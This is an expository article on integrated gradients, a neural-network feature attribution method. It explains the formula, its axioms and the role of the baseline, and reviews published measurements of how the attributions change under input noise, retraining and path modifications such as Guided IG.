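# Sensitivity of integrated gradients to input noise, model retraining and spurious features

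## Integrated gradients and three criticisms of it

Integrated gradients (IG) divides a neural network's output among the features of its input. If an image classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.99 for "reflex camera", IG returns one number per pixel, and those numbers add up to 0.99 minus the score the network gives a blank reference image. Google researchers Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and it is now among the most widely used of its kind. Critics tend to make three criticisms together: that the scores shift when someone adds a little noise to the input, that they change when the network is retrained, and that they cannot show whether a network depends on a feature it should ignore.

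Such methods are called feature attribution methods. They give each input feature a score, called an attribution, meant to show how much that feature contributed to a model's output on one example. A doctor might want these scores to find out which part of an eye scan led to a network's diagnosis, and developers use them to look for bugs. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the word "charles" pushed the network towards "yes or no", an unwanted correlation.

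### Gradient maps and saturation

The simplest attribution is the gradient map, the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature at one input. In a linear model, this derivative is the feature's coefficient, which practitioners routinely inspect. In a deep network, it is only the slope at a single point, which may be near zero where the feature has already had its full effect.

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x = 1 and then stays level. It is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole difference. But the derivative at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient map assigns x an attribution of 0. This problem is called saturation, where small changes to a feature hardly change the output at that point, although the feature matters over a larger range.

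Real networks saturate too, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and scaled the brightness of each from zero (black) up to normal. GoogLeNet's score for its top label rose and then flattened for every image, and for most of them it flattened by about a fifth of full brightness. The scores also flattened when measured before the network's last step, which converts them into probabilities, so that step cannot be the whole explanation.

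The same paper gives an example where this misleads. On a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To check whether the network used those regions, the researchers blacked them out, and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966.

### The formula

IG replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes. It needs a second input besides the one under study: the baseline, often an all-black image or a vector of zeros, which stands for the absence of any signal. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

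IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The expression in the inner brackets is a point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. At α = 0 it is the baseline, at α = 1 the input, and at α = 0.2, with a black baseline, the photograph at a fifth of its brightness. The partial derivative is the gradient at that point, and the integral averages it over the line. The factor in front is how much the feature changes from baseline to input, and multiplying by it converts the average gradient into an amount of output.

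For min(x, 1) at x = 2, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so IG is 1.

With two features, the method also has to divide credit. Let f = x₁·x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), so the line consists of the points (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3α on the line and averages 3/2. Multiplying by the distance 2 gives x₁ a score of 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 2α on the line and averages 1. Multiplying by the distance 3 gives x₂ a score of 3 as well. The two scores add up to 6, the value of the function at the input. Multiplying the gradients at the input, 3 and 2, by the feature values would instead give 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn,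 2023) derives a general rule for products of powers of variables measured from the baseline, under which each variable's share of the credit is proportional to its exponent. Integrated gradients therefore splits the credit for x₁·x₂ evenly, while in x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ the first variable would get 100/101 of it.

For a real network, one replaces the integral with the average of the gradients at m evenly spaced points on the line. In the product example, with points at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, each feature gets 3(1 + 1/m) instead of 3. Twenty steps give a total of 6.3, which is 5% too high, and a hundred steps give 6.06. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They also recommended comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output between input and baseline,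 and adding steps if the two don't match.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two numbers equals the total numerical error of the path integral, so the check is valid for the total. But it can miss errors in single features, because these can cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the correct scores are 1 and −1. A single step yields 2 and −2, which also sum to the correct total of 0.

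It is also safer to check individual scores against a sum with many more steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports such a comparison for attributions to 16,384 pathways inside an image network, with a black baseline. The total was off by less than 1% even at the coarsest setting, and at 64 steps the top-ranked pathways overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps on the vast majority of images. Spacing the points unevenly can make better use of the computation. The error bound in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) grows with how fast the gradient changes along the line and with the square of the step length, which favours short steps where the gradient changes fast. These errors matter for the criticisms because an experimenter who takes too few steps may mistake the error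 of the sum for instability of the method.

### The properties, and other paths

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG mainly from its mathematical properties. They doubted that experiments could reliably evaluate an attribution method, because when an attribution looks wrong, the cause may be the method, the model, or the way the experimenter altered the data.

The most important property is completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This holds because, at each point on the path, multiplying each derivative by the difference between that feature's input and baseline values, then summing, gives the rate at which the output changes along the path. Integrating that rate gives the total change. Completeness fixes the failure in the min(x, 1) example, because if only one feature differs from the baseline and the output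 differs too, that feature must receive the entire difference. This last requirement is called "sensitivity" in the 2017 paper, but it has nothing to do with noise.

Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, even if their weights differ. IG has this property because gradients depend only on the function. Several other attribution methods lack it, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the layers by special rules. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that retraining a network from a different starting point can produce different weights, and that attributions ought not to differ if the function is the same.

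IG also gives zero to any feature that the function does not depend on, and its attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Together, these properties imply that in a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this linearity.

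Any route from baseline to input, straight or not, defines a "path" method that satisfies completeness and implementation invariance. In the product example, a route could raise x₁ from 0 to 2 and then raise x₂ from 0 to 3. The output does not change while x₁ moves, because x₂ is still zero, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 6. Raising x₂ first reverses the scores. Averaging over all such orders gives the Shapley value, an older rule from game theory, which here agrees with IG at 3 and 3. The two methods disagree for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, where IG gives the whole output of 1 to x₁ and the Shapley value gives each feature a half. The 2017 paper concedes that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

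That paper nevertheless claimed a special status for IG, on the grounds that path methods are the only ones with the properties above and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Neither claim holds as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first claim to a theorem on sharing costs. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, and these assumptions do not carry over to neural networks. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, constructed other paths that also treat interchangeable features alike, although they saw no reason to prefer them. Adding further requirements restores uniqueness. One such requirement is that changing units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change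 the scores. The disputes over noise, retraining and spurious features depend on completeness and implementation invariance, which these corrections do not affect.

### What the baseline does

IG scores are measured relative to a baseline, so they depend on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline in the product example is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores 3. These add up to 5, the new difference in output between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is (2, 0), x₁ scores 0 because it has the same value in the baseline and the input.

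That second case causes trouble. Suppose a model that predicts a patient's risk has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient arrives with a reading of 0. With the usual baseline of all zeros, blood sugar receives a score of exactly 0, even though the reading would be fatal and is why the model predicts high risk. With a normal reading as the baseline, blood sugar could receive most of the credit for the same patient and the same network.

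The same problem arises with images. With a black baseline, black pixels receive no credit, even when they are part of the object, as in a picture of a blackbird. In *A Note About*, a short reply to critics of the method, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) point out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are black and so get zero from any network. Maps from two models can therefore look alike because they share these zeros, regardless of how similar the models are.

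The 2017 advice was to choose a baseline with no signal and a near-zero model score, such as a black image or pure noise. In medicine that may not be enough. For instance, recordings of pressure in the gullet can show disease as an absence of the normal pattern, so a zero baseline resembles the disease and cancels the attributions in the regions that matter. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, instead used a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same image as the baseline. On three medical datasets, this gave more faithful attributions than zeros, blurred copies or noise. The healthy image is a better-chosen comparison, though one could also read it as a cure for a defect in IG. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that attributions mean something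 only relative to choices such as baseline and path, and that researchers should report those choices with the map.

### Three different questions

Critics of integrated gradients usually cite Smilkov and colleagues (2017) on input noise, Hooker and colleagues (2019) on model retraining, and Bilodeau and colleagues on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but should not affect the decision. Each criticism raises a different question, and answering one settles little about the others.

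**The IG map can change a lot when the input barely changes.** Take f = max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline. At (1.01, 1), IG gives 1.01 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. At (1, 1.01) it does the reverse, although the output is the same. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that if a model's gradient varies smoothly enough, IG cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They also proved that such a limit need not hold for networks with the kinks that max and similar functions introduce.

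The flip is not a fault, because the model's behaviour changed too. At (1.01, 1) a slight change in x₁ alters the output and a slight change in x₂ does not, while at (1, 1.01) the reverse is true. A map that stayed the same would have hidden this difference. A changing map is a fault only if the behaviour it describes has not changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, make this objection to a common measure of stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the input and requires only that the predicted label stay the same. In a small network trained on toy data, they found slightly altered inputs that kept their predicted label even though their internal representations moved far away, close to those of the other class. They proposed dividing by the change in the representation or in the output instead.

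**Does the map change, or lose its value, when someone retrains the network?** Implementation invariance offers less protection here than it seems to, because it covers only networks that agree on every possible input. Suppose that x₁ is always either 0 or 2 in the data. Then x₁·x₂ and x₁²·x₂/2 agree on every example from the data. At (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, IG gives 3 and 3 for x₁·x₂, but 4 and 2 for x₁²·x₂/2. Both answers are correct, because the functions differ along the path between the baseline and the input, where there are no data. So two retrained networks with identical test results may have different correct maps.

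The method can also contribute to the difference. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared heat maps of chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning, on 2,430 images that all its networks classified correctly both times. With the LayerCAM method, the maps of an InceptionV3 network overlapped more than those of a DenseNet201 (0.777 against 0.699). With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed (0.643 against 0.690). The study did not test IG, but the reversal is reason enough not to judge a model's stability from a single kind of map.

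Whether an attribution map loses value is a separate question from whether it changes. One way to test a ranking of pixels is to delete the top-ranked ones and measure how far the network's score falls. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues found that on 150 images the score fell further with IG's ranking than with the gradient's. They acknowledged that the score may fall merely because the damaged image resembles nothing in the training data. To get around this, Hooker and colleagues retrained networks on the damaged images. They therefore measured the accuracy of new networks and did not compare maps from before and after retraining.

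**Does the map show whether the model relies on a given feature?** Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a network that may be using a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. A map's stability doesn't answer this question, since a method that returned the same map for every input and every network would be perfectly stable but worthless. The answer depends on what "relies on" means. At x = 2, the function min(x, 1) has a gradient of 0, which correctly reflects that small changes in x don't affect the output. IG correctly gives x a score of 1, because it measures the difference in output between x = 0 and x = 2. It is a mistake to conclude from the score that a small change in x would alter the output, or from the gradient that x never mattered.

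## Measurements of attributions under small input noise

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) investigated why gradient maps of photographs look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over places where a person sees nothing important. Their only measurement under noise was of the plain gradient, and they used IG only to compare its pictures with their own. Critics who say that IG is sensitive to input noise usually cite this paper, although it didn't measure that.

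### What the SmoothGrad paper measured

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" tracks the gradient at one pixel as a photograph moves in a straight line towards a noisy copy. The noise is a single sample from N(0, 0.01²), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Pixel scales usually span one or two units, so this noise is about 1% of the range or less, and the original and noisy photographs look identical to a person. The paper plots the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values, each as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient at that point on the line. All three derivatives swing widely, although the network classifies every image on the line correctly.

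This illustration uses one pixel, one photograph and one draw of noise. It plots a curve for the gradient but not for integrated gradients.

"Noise" can mean either the speckle within a single map or the change in a map when its input changes slightly. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the two are linked. If a pixel's derivative fluctuates with every tiny change in the image, its value at any particular image is partly accidental, and a map of such values looks speckled. They pointed out that ordinary training gives no reason to expect smooth derivatives. Most image networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0), and the derivative of that function jumps at zero.

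They called this explanation a conjecture supported by a plausibility argument, and asked for further evidence for or against it. They also said the speckle might be accurate, because scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here M is the gradient map for the class in question and n is the number of copies. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10–20% of the pixel range best balanced the map's sharpness against keeping the structure of the image. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. A σ of this size is at least ten times the noise in their plot of derivatives, so SmoothGrad measures the network's average gradient over a fairly wide neighbourhood of visibly grainy images.

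The SmoothGrad paper compares its maps with those of IG and the plain gradient by inspecting a random sample of 200 images, using an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Averaging IG maps over noisy copies of each image in the same way also made them look better.

IG maps can look speckled, and averaging makes them look cleaner, but neither observation measures how much a map changes when its input changes. How an IG map looks is also a poor guide to the network's gradients, because IG multiplies them by pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues noted that this multiplication can copy an edge from the photograph into the map even where the gradients have none.

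### Whether gradient noise carries over to IG

IG averages gradients along a path, which can cancel the kind of fluctuation shown in their plot. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is a straight line with a tiny ripple. Its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11. The derivative is about 11 at x = 0.9990 and about −9 at x = 1.0022, so a gradient map flips from strongly positive to strongly negative when the input moves by 0.3%.

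The IG score barely changes. With one feature and a baseline of 0, completeness makes the score equal to f(x) − f(0), which never differs from x by more than 0.01. Between those two inputs, the score rises only from about 0.9987 to 1.0019. The same is true of a sum of such functions over many features, because IG then scores each feature using only that feature's function.

But the cancellation only happens if the path crosses the ripples. The ripples of g(x₁, x₂) = 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) run parallel to the diagonal, so the line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) runs along a ripple, where x₁ − x₂ = 0. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 10 everywhere on this line, so nothing cancels, and IG gives 10 to x₁ and −10 to x₂. If x₁ increases by π/1000, or about 0.003, the new line crosses exactly half a wave. The derivatives average to zero over that half wave, so both scores become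 0.

The output is 0 at both inputs and never exceeds 0.01. Yet a ripple too small to matter to the output dominates one IG map and is absent from the other. Completeness cannot prevent this because it fixes only the sum of the scores, which is 0 whether the scores are 10 and −10 or both 0.

Kinks have the same effect, but more abruptly. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) shifts the entire attribution of 1.01 from x₁ to x₂, because the feature that is larger at the input is larger all along the path and receives all the attribution. The switch is still complete when the inputs are much closer together, such as (1.0001, 1) and (1, 1.0001).

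The swap depends on the baseline. The kink is on the line x₁ = x₂, which passes through (0, 0), so a path from (0, 0) stays on one side of it. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the scores at the original two inputs are (0.51, 0) and about (0.49, 0.02), which differ only slightly because the path to the second input crosses the kink just before its end.

With the usual all-zero baseline, the averaging in IG may not smooth out the gradient's jumps in a ReLU network. If the network has no bias terms (the constants that each layer normally adds) and IG is applied to the score before its conversion to a probability, scaling the input scales the value of every unit by the same factor. No unit then switches on or off along the line from zero, so the gradient is constant on that line. IG is then exactly the gradient times the input and keeps all of the gradient's jumps. Real networks usually have biases,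 and their paths cross many points where units switch on or off, so one has to measure how much fluctuation the averaging removes.

### A limit on how far IG can move

For smooth functions there is a limit that one can calculate in advance. Write Gᵢ(x) for the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the line from the baseline x′ to x, so that IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·Gᵢ(x). For a nearby input y, adding and subtracting the same term gives

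IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − yᵢ)·Gᵢ(x) + (yᵢ − x′ᵢ)·(Gᵢ(x) − Gᵢ(y))

The first part comes from the change in the feature itself, and the second from the change in the average gradient. We assume that the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ never exceeds M in absolute value and that the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes between any two points by at most L times the distance between them.

The first part is then at most M·‖x − y‖. For the second, compare the two lines at the same fraction α of the way from the baseline. The points there are α·‖x − y‖ apart, so the derivatives differ by at most L·α·‖x − y‖. Since α averages 1/2 over the line, the average gradients differ by at most L/2 times ‖x − y‖. Together,

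|IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(y)| ≤ (M + L·|yᵢ − x′ᵢ|/2)·‖x − y‖

Lundstrom and colleagues proved this using the feature's full range instead of |yᵢ − x′ᵢ|, which gives one constant valid for all inputs.

The factor 1/2 appears because both lines start at the same baseline and gradually move apart. If one instead multiplies the gradient at the input by the distance from the baseline, with no averaging, the same argument gives the same bound without the 1/2. Averaging therefore improves the worst-case guarantee by no more than a factor of two.

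Attributions often change much less than the bound permits. For the one-feature ripple, moving from 0.9990 to 1.0022, the bound permits a change of about 16 and the actual change is 0.003. The bound is closer for the diagonal ripple, where it permits a change of about 22 and the actual change is 10.

The bound does not apply to ReLU networks because they have no finite L. The derivative of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so two points on either side can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount. A much weaker limit still holds. Since the average gradient cannot exceed M in magnitude, the score of feature i lies between −M·|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| and M·|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, and at worst it can jump from one end of that range to the other.

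Lundstrom and colleagues used the function |x₁ − x₂| as a counterexample, with a baseline of (0, 0). A network can build this function from two ReLU units. The score of x₁ is −1 at (1, 1 + ε/2) and 1 at (1, 1 − ε/2), however small ε is, even though the output at both inputs is ε/2.

A more recent bound covers the smallest possible network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, considered f(x) = H(w·x), a single layer that applies a smooth function H to a weighted sum of the features. Let S₁ be the steepest slope of H and S₂ its greatest curvature, that is, the largest values of |H′| and |H″|. When the input moves from x to y, the gradient map as a whole changes by at most S₂·‖w‖²·‖x − y‖, and the IG map by at most

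(S₁·‖w‖ + ½·S₂·‖w‖²·‖x − x′‖)·‖x − y‖

This bound has the same form as the general one, with S₁·‖w‖ replacing M and S₂·‖w‖² replacing L. The IG and gradient bounds are in different units, because a gradient measures output per unit of input and an IG score measures output. The extra term in the IG bound therefore does not mean that IG is less stable.

Bhusal and colleagues used the bound to argue that networks with smoother gradients should have steadier maps, and they tested ways of training such networks, which the next section covers. The bound leaves out the worst case for deep networks. In a single-layer model, IG gives feature i the fraction wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / w·(x − x′) of the output difference, whatever H is. These fractions vary smoothly with the input unless the denominator is close to zero. The swap in max(x₁, x₂) cannot be written this way because it depends on which feature is larger.

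### Direct measurements on IG

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measured IG and plain gradients side by side. Their measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in a map Φ that any small change of the input can cause:

SENS(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y within distance r of x

Testing every y is impossible, so they drew 50 random ones for each image, changing each pixel value by up to 0.1, and kept the largest change in the map. They scaled each map to length 1 before comparing, so that only its pattern counted, then averaged the results over 50 images. Identical maps score 0, maps with nothing in common score about 1.41, and exactly opposite maps score 2.

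They also repeated the test with smoothed maps, each the average of the maps at 200 random points within 0.2 of the image. This is SmoothGrad with uniform instead of Gaussian noise.

| Images | Multiplied by input? | Gradient | IG | Gradient, smoothed | IG, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| MNIST | yes | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
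| ImageNet | yes | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

(CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.)

IG was less sensitive than the gradient in all four comparisons, but only by 6% to 20%, and it was still far from stable. For two maps of length 1, IG's distance of 0.93 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.57 and the gradient's 1.16 to 0.33, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

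The second column of the table matters because IG normally multiplies by the input (strictly, the input minus the baseline) and a gradient map doesn't. Yeh and colleagues reported results with and without this multiplication separately. On MNIST, multiplying the gradient by the input lowered its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.56, while averaging along the path without multiplying lowered it only to 0.77. The multiplication therefore seems to account for most of the stability of ordinary IG maps on these digits, probably because it gives the black background almost no attribution, whatever the network. Comparing ordinary IG with a raw gradient map risks attributing this effect to the path averaging.

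Fifty random draws are very few for an image with over 100,000 values and will almost certainly miss the worst change, so the true maximum is larger. The figures may also overstate the instability of the attributions, because the definition does not require the network's behaviour, or even its predicted label, to stay the same. Some of the change may correctly reflect the network behaving differently at y.

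Yeh and colleagues did not treat low sensitivity as a goal in itself, since a map that never changes scores a perfect 0. They paired the measure with infidelity, the average squared error when one uses the map to predict how the output responds to larger changes in the input. They proved that a smoothed map's max-sensitivity can be no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original maps around the input. But too much smoothing can increase infidelity. As they widened the smoothing of gradient maps on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose.

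Another way to measure sensitivity to noise is to check whether the top-ranked pixels stay the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by a fixed amount. When that amount was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of gradients, DeepLIFT and IG. They computed IG with 100 steps, using an average image as the baseline.

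This is the most direct evidence that random noise disrupts IG's attributions, and on this measure it disrupted the gradient's too. Still, an overlap of 30% is well above chance. A photograph at the size such networks use has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated rankings would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise changed small pockets within the maps but left their overall shape largely intact. These changes are probably tolerable for someone who uses IG to see which region of a photograph mattered, but not for someone who relies on the values of individual pixels.

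When Ghorbani and colleagues chose perturbations to change the maps while keeping the predicted label the same, all three kinds of map changed far more than under random noise. IG maps were the hardest to change.

They attributed the fragility to the network and did not conclude that the methods are broken, since two different maps can each be correct for their own input, as in the max example. This defence also applies to IG, but it does little to help a doctor who sees two different maps for what looks like the same scan.

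Explanation methods that don't use gradients are also sensitive to input noise. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added normally distributed noise to handwritten digits and compared several explanation methods on a network whose class probability barely changed. The explanations from all the methods changed considerably, and LIME's changed the most. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image and uses no gradients, so noisy gradients cannot explain this result.

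### Measurements from 2026

Newer studies give conflicting results on whether IG is steadier than the gradient. Bhusal and colleagues measured both with relative output stability, one of the measures Agarwal and colleagues proposed. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's class scores, and takes the largest value over nearby inputs that keep the predicted label. Lower values mean steadier maps. They averaged the results over 1,000 test images per dataset, and the figures here are for networks with ordinary training.

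| Images | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 5.56 |

IG did better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and clearly worse on the two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The CIFAR-10 result reverses the order that Yeh and colleagues found.

The two measures differ in ways that could produce such a reversal. Relative output stability divides each pixel's change by its original score, so pixels with scores near zero count heavily. IG maps concentrate their scores on fewer pixels than gradient maps do, which leaves more near-zero scores and might make IG look less stable. But this cannot fully explain the reversal, because the difference in concentration was largest on Fashion-MNIST, where IG did better than the gradient. On this evidence, whether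 IG is more stable than the gradient depends on the measure and the dataset.

Bhusal and colleagues also compared attribution maps before and after adding normally distributed noise to the input that left the prediction unchanged. In networks with ordinary training, the maps quickly became less similar as the noise grew.

Researchers have proposed many variants of IG to reduce noise, but one recent test suggests that they do not always succeed. *FRInGe* (2026) compares the max-sensitivity of standard IG with that of a variant that follows a different path, using 64 images for each of six networks. Standard IG had the lower median on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and Inception-v3, while the variant did on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The variant's developers concluded that the results did not support a general stability advantage for it.

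All six are convolutional designs from the mid-2010s, as are most of the networks in this literature. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) covers a more current case, a detector of AI-generated images. Some of the methods it tests were made for vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many systems. On 184 images, IG and two versions of Grad-CAM (which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients) had max-sensitivities between 0.91 and 1.09. If the researchers scaled the attribution maps to length 1, as Yeh and colleagues did, the change was about as large as the map itself. The researchers reported that noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 changed the ranking of the pixels almost arbitrarily.

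In the same test, IG had an infidelity of 3.31, compared with about 1.1 to 1.2 for constant maps that ignore the image. On this detector, IG was unstable and also predicted the effect of changing the image less accurately than maps with no information about it, so close tracking of the network cannot explain its instability. This result comes from a single system and may not hold for other transformers. None of these studies measured IG on a language model, where one would have to add the noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words.

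## Experiments that change the path or the model to reduce noise

To get cleaner IG maps, researchers have changed the path, the weighting of the gradients along it, or the network itself. Each change also tests a suspected cause of the noise, which gains support if removing it makes the maps steadier. But many of these experiments did not measure steadiness. Some scored how well a map fits the object in the photograph, which is closer to visual neatness. Others measured fidelity, meaning how well the map predicts changes in the output when pixels are removed or restored. A variant can improve one of these scores and worsen another.

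### Gradients from the saturated part of the path

The path that IG follows has a rising part and a flat, saturated part, which is often longer. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured what each part contributes. They cut the path at α*, the point where the output first passes 90% of its total rise, and computed IG separately on either side:

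LeftIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (integral of ∂F/∂xᵢ from α = 0 to α*)

RightIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (integral of ∂F/∂xᵢ from α = α* to 1)

The two maps add up to the ordinary IG map. By completeness, the left scores sum to 90% of the output difference and the right scores to 10%.

On 2,500 ImageNet photographs, the right map was on average 2.5 times as long as the left map for Inception-v3, and over 1.7 times as long for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. A map's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The right map's scores can be large even when their sum is small, because positive and negative scores cancel. The flat part also takes up most of the path, since Inception-v3 reached 90% of its rise at α = 0.28 on average. The full IG map resembled the right map (cosine similarity 0.88) more than the left one (0.63).

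Miglani and colleagues measured stability using max-sensitivity with ten random perturbations per image, dividing the change in each map by the map's original length. Dropping the saturated part lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.53 on Inception-v3, from 0.81 to 0.77 on ResNet-50 and from 0.71 to 0.60 on VGG-19. Fidelity also improved on all three networks, as the left map gave a wider gap between the output after removing the top-ranked pixels and the output after removing the bottom-ranked ones. Saturated gradients are therefore one source of noise, but most of the sensitivity remained without them.

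Some of the gain may come simply from using a shorter path. The left map is exactly the ordinary IG map of the image at α*, a faded copy of the photograph. The paths to a clean and a noisy photograph differ most near their ends, and the left map leaves out that stretch. It could therefore change less even if the gradients were equally noisy everywhere.

This variant keeps implementation invariance and still gives zero attribution to features the network ignores. Completeness holds only up to the chosen 90%, and linearity fails because α* depends on the network.

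Applying IG to the class probability, instead of the score before the network's last step, can have a similar effect. If the probability is p, the last step multiplies the gradient of that class's score by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This shrinks saturated gradients, but only when the network is nearly certain. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also gives more weight to the part of the path where the output changes quickly. In its illustration, the gradient at α = 0.02 alone looks like a clear picture of the object, judging by eye.

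### Steep gradients on the straight path

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, attributed the noise to the straight-line path. On an example photograph, the gradient stayed large from α = 0.3 onwards although the output hardly changed. Gradients at different points on the path also tended to point in similar directions, so they accumulated instead of cancelling. The ripple parallel to the diagonal in the previous section behaves the same way.

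Their method, Guided IG, takes a different route from the baseline to the photograph:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting with the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final value, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add each one's derivative times its movement to its score.
4. Repeat until every pixel matches the photograph.

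Guided IG delays changing pixels with steep derivatives, because those derivatives may have shrunk by the time it changes them. The path can move far from the straight line, so an optional setting forces it to return to the line at a fixed number of evenly spaced "anchors". Guided IG still satisfies completeness and implementation invariance, and it still gives a score of zero to features that don't affect the network's output. It does not satisfy linearity in general, because two networks can have different paths.

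Kapishnikov and colleagues' main test scored how well the maps matched human annotations of the object, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With Inception v2 on ImageNet, the score rose from 0.655 for IG to 0.712 for Guided IG. This score reflects how neatly a map picks out the object more than how faithfully it represents the network's behavior. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, scored 0.610 on the same images, and on a second collection, Open Images, it scored 0.606 against 0.557 for IG. The researchers did not measure how adding noise to the input changed the maps.

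A second test came closer to measuring fidelity, because it revealed only the highlighted regions and recorded the network's confidence. On this test, Guided IG with 20 anchors scored higher than IG on all four networks, but without anchors it scored lower than IG on Open Images (0.634 against 0.694). On 165 retina scans, Guided IG without anchors had an annotation score of 0.619, below both IG (0.833) and the edge detector (0.643). With 20 anchors, it scored 0.863.

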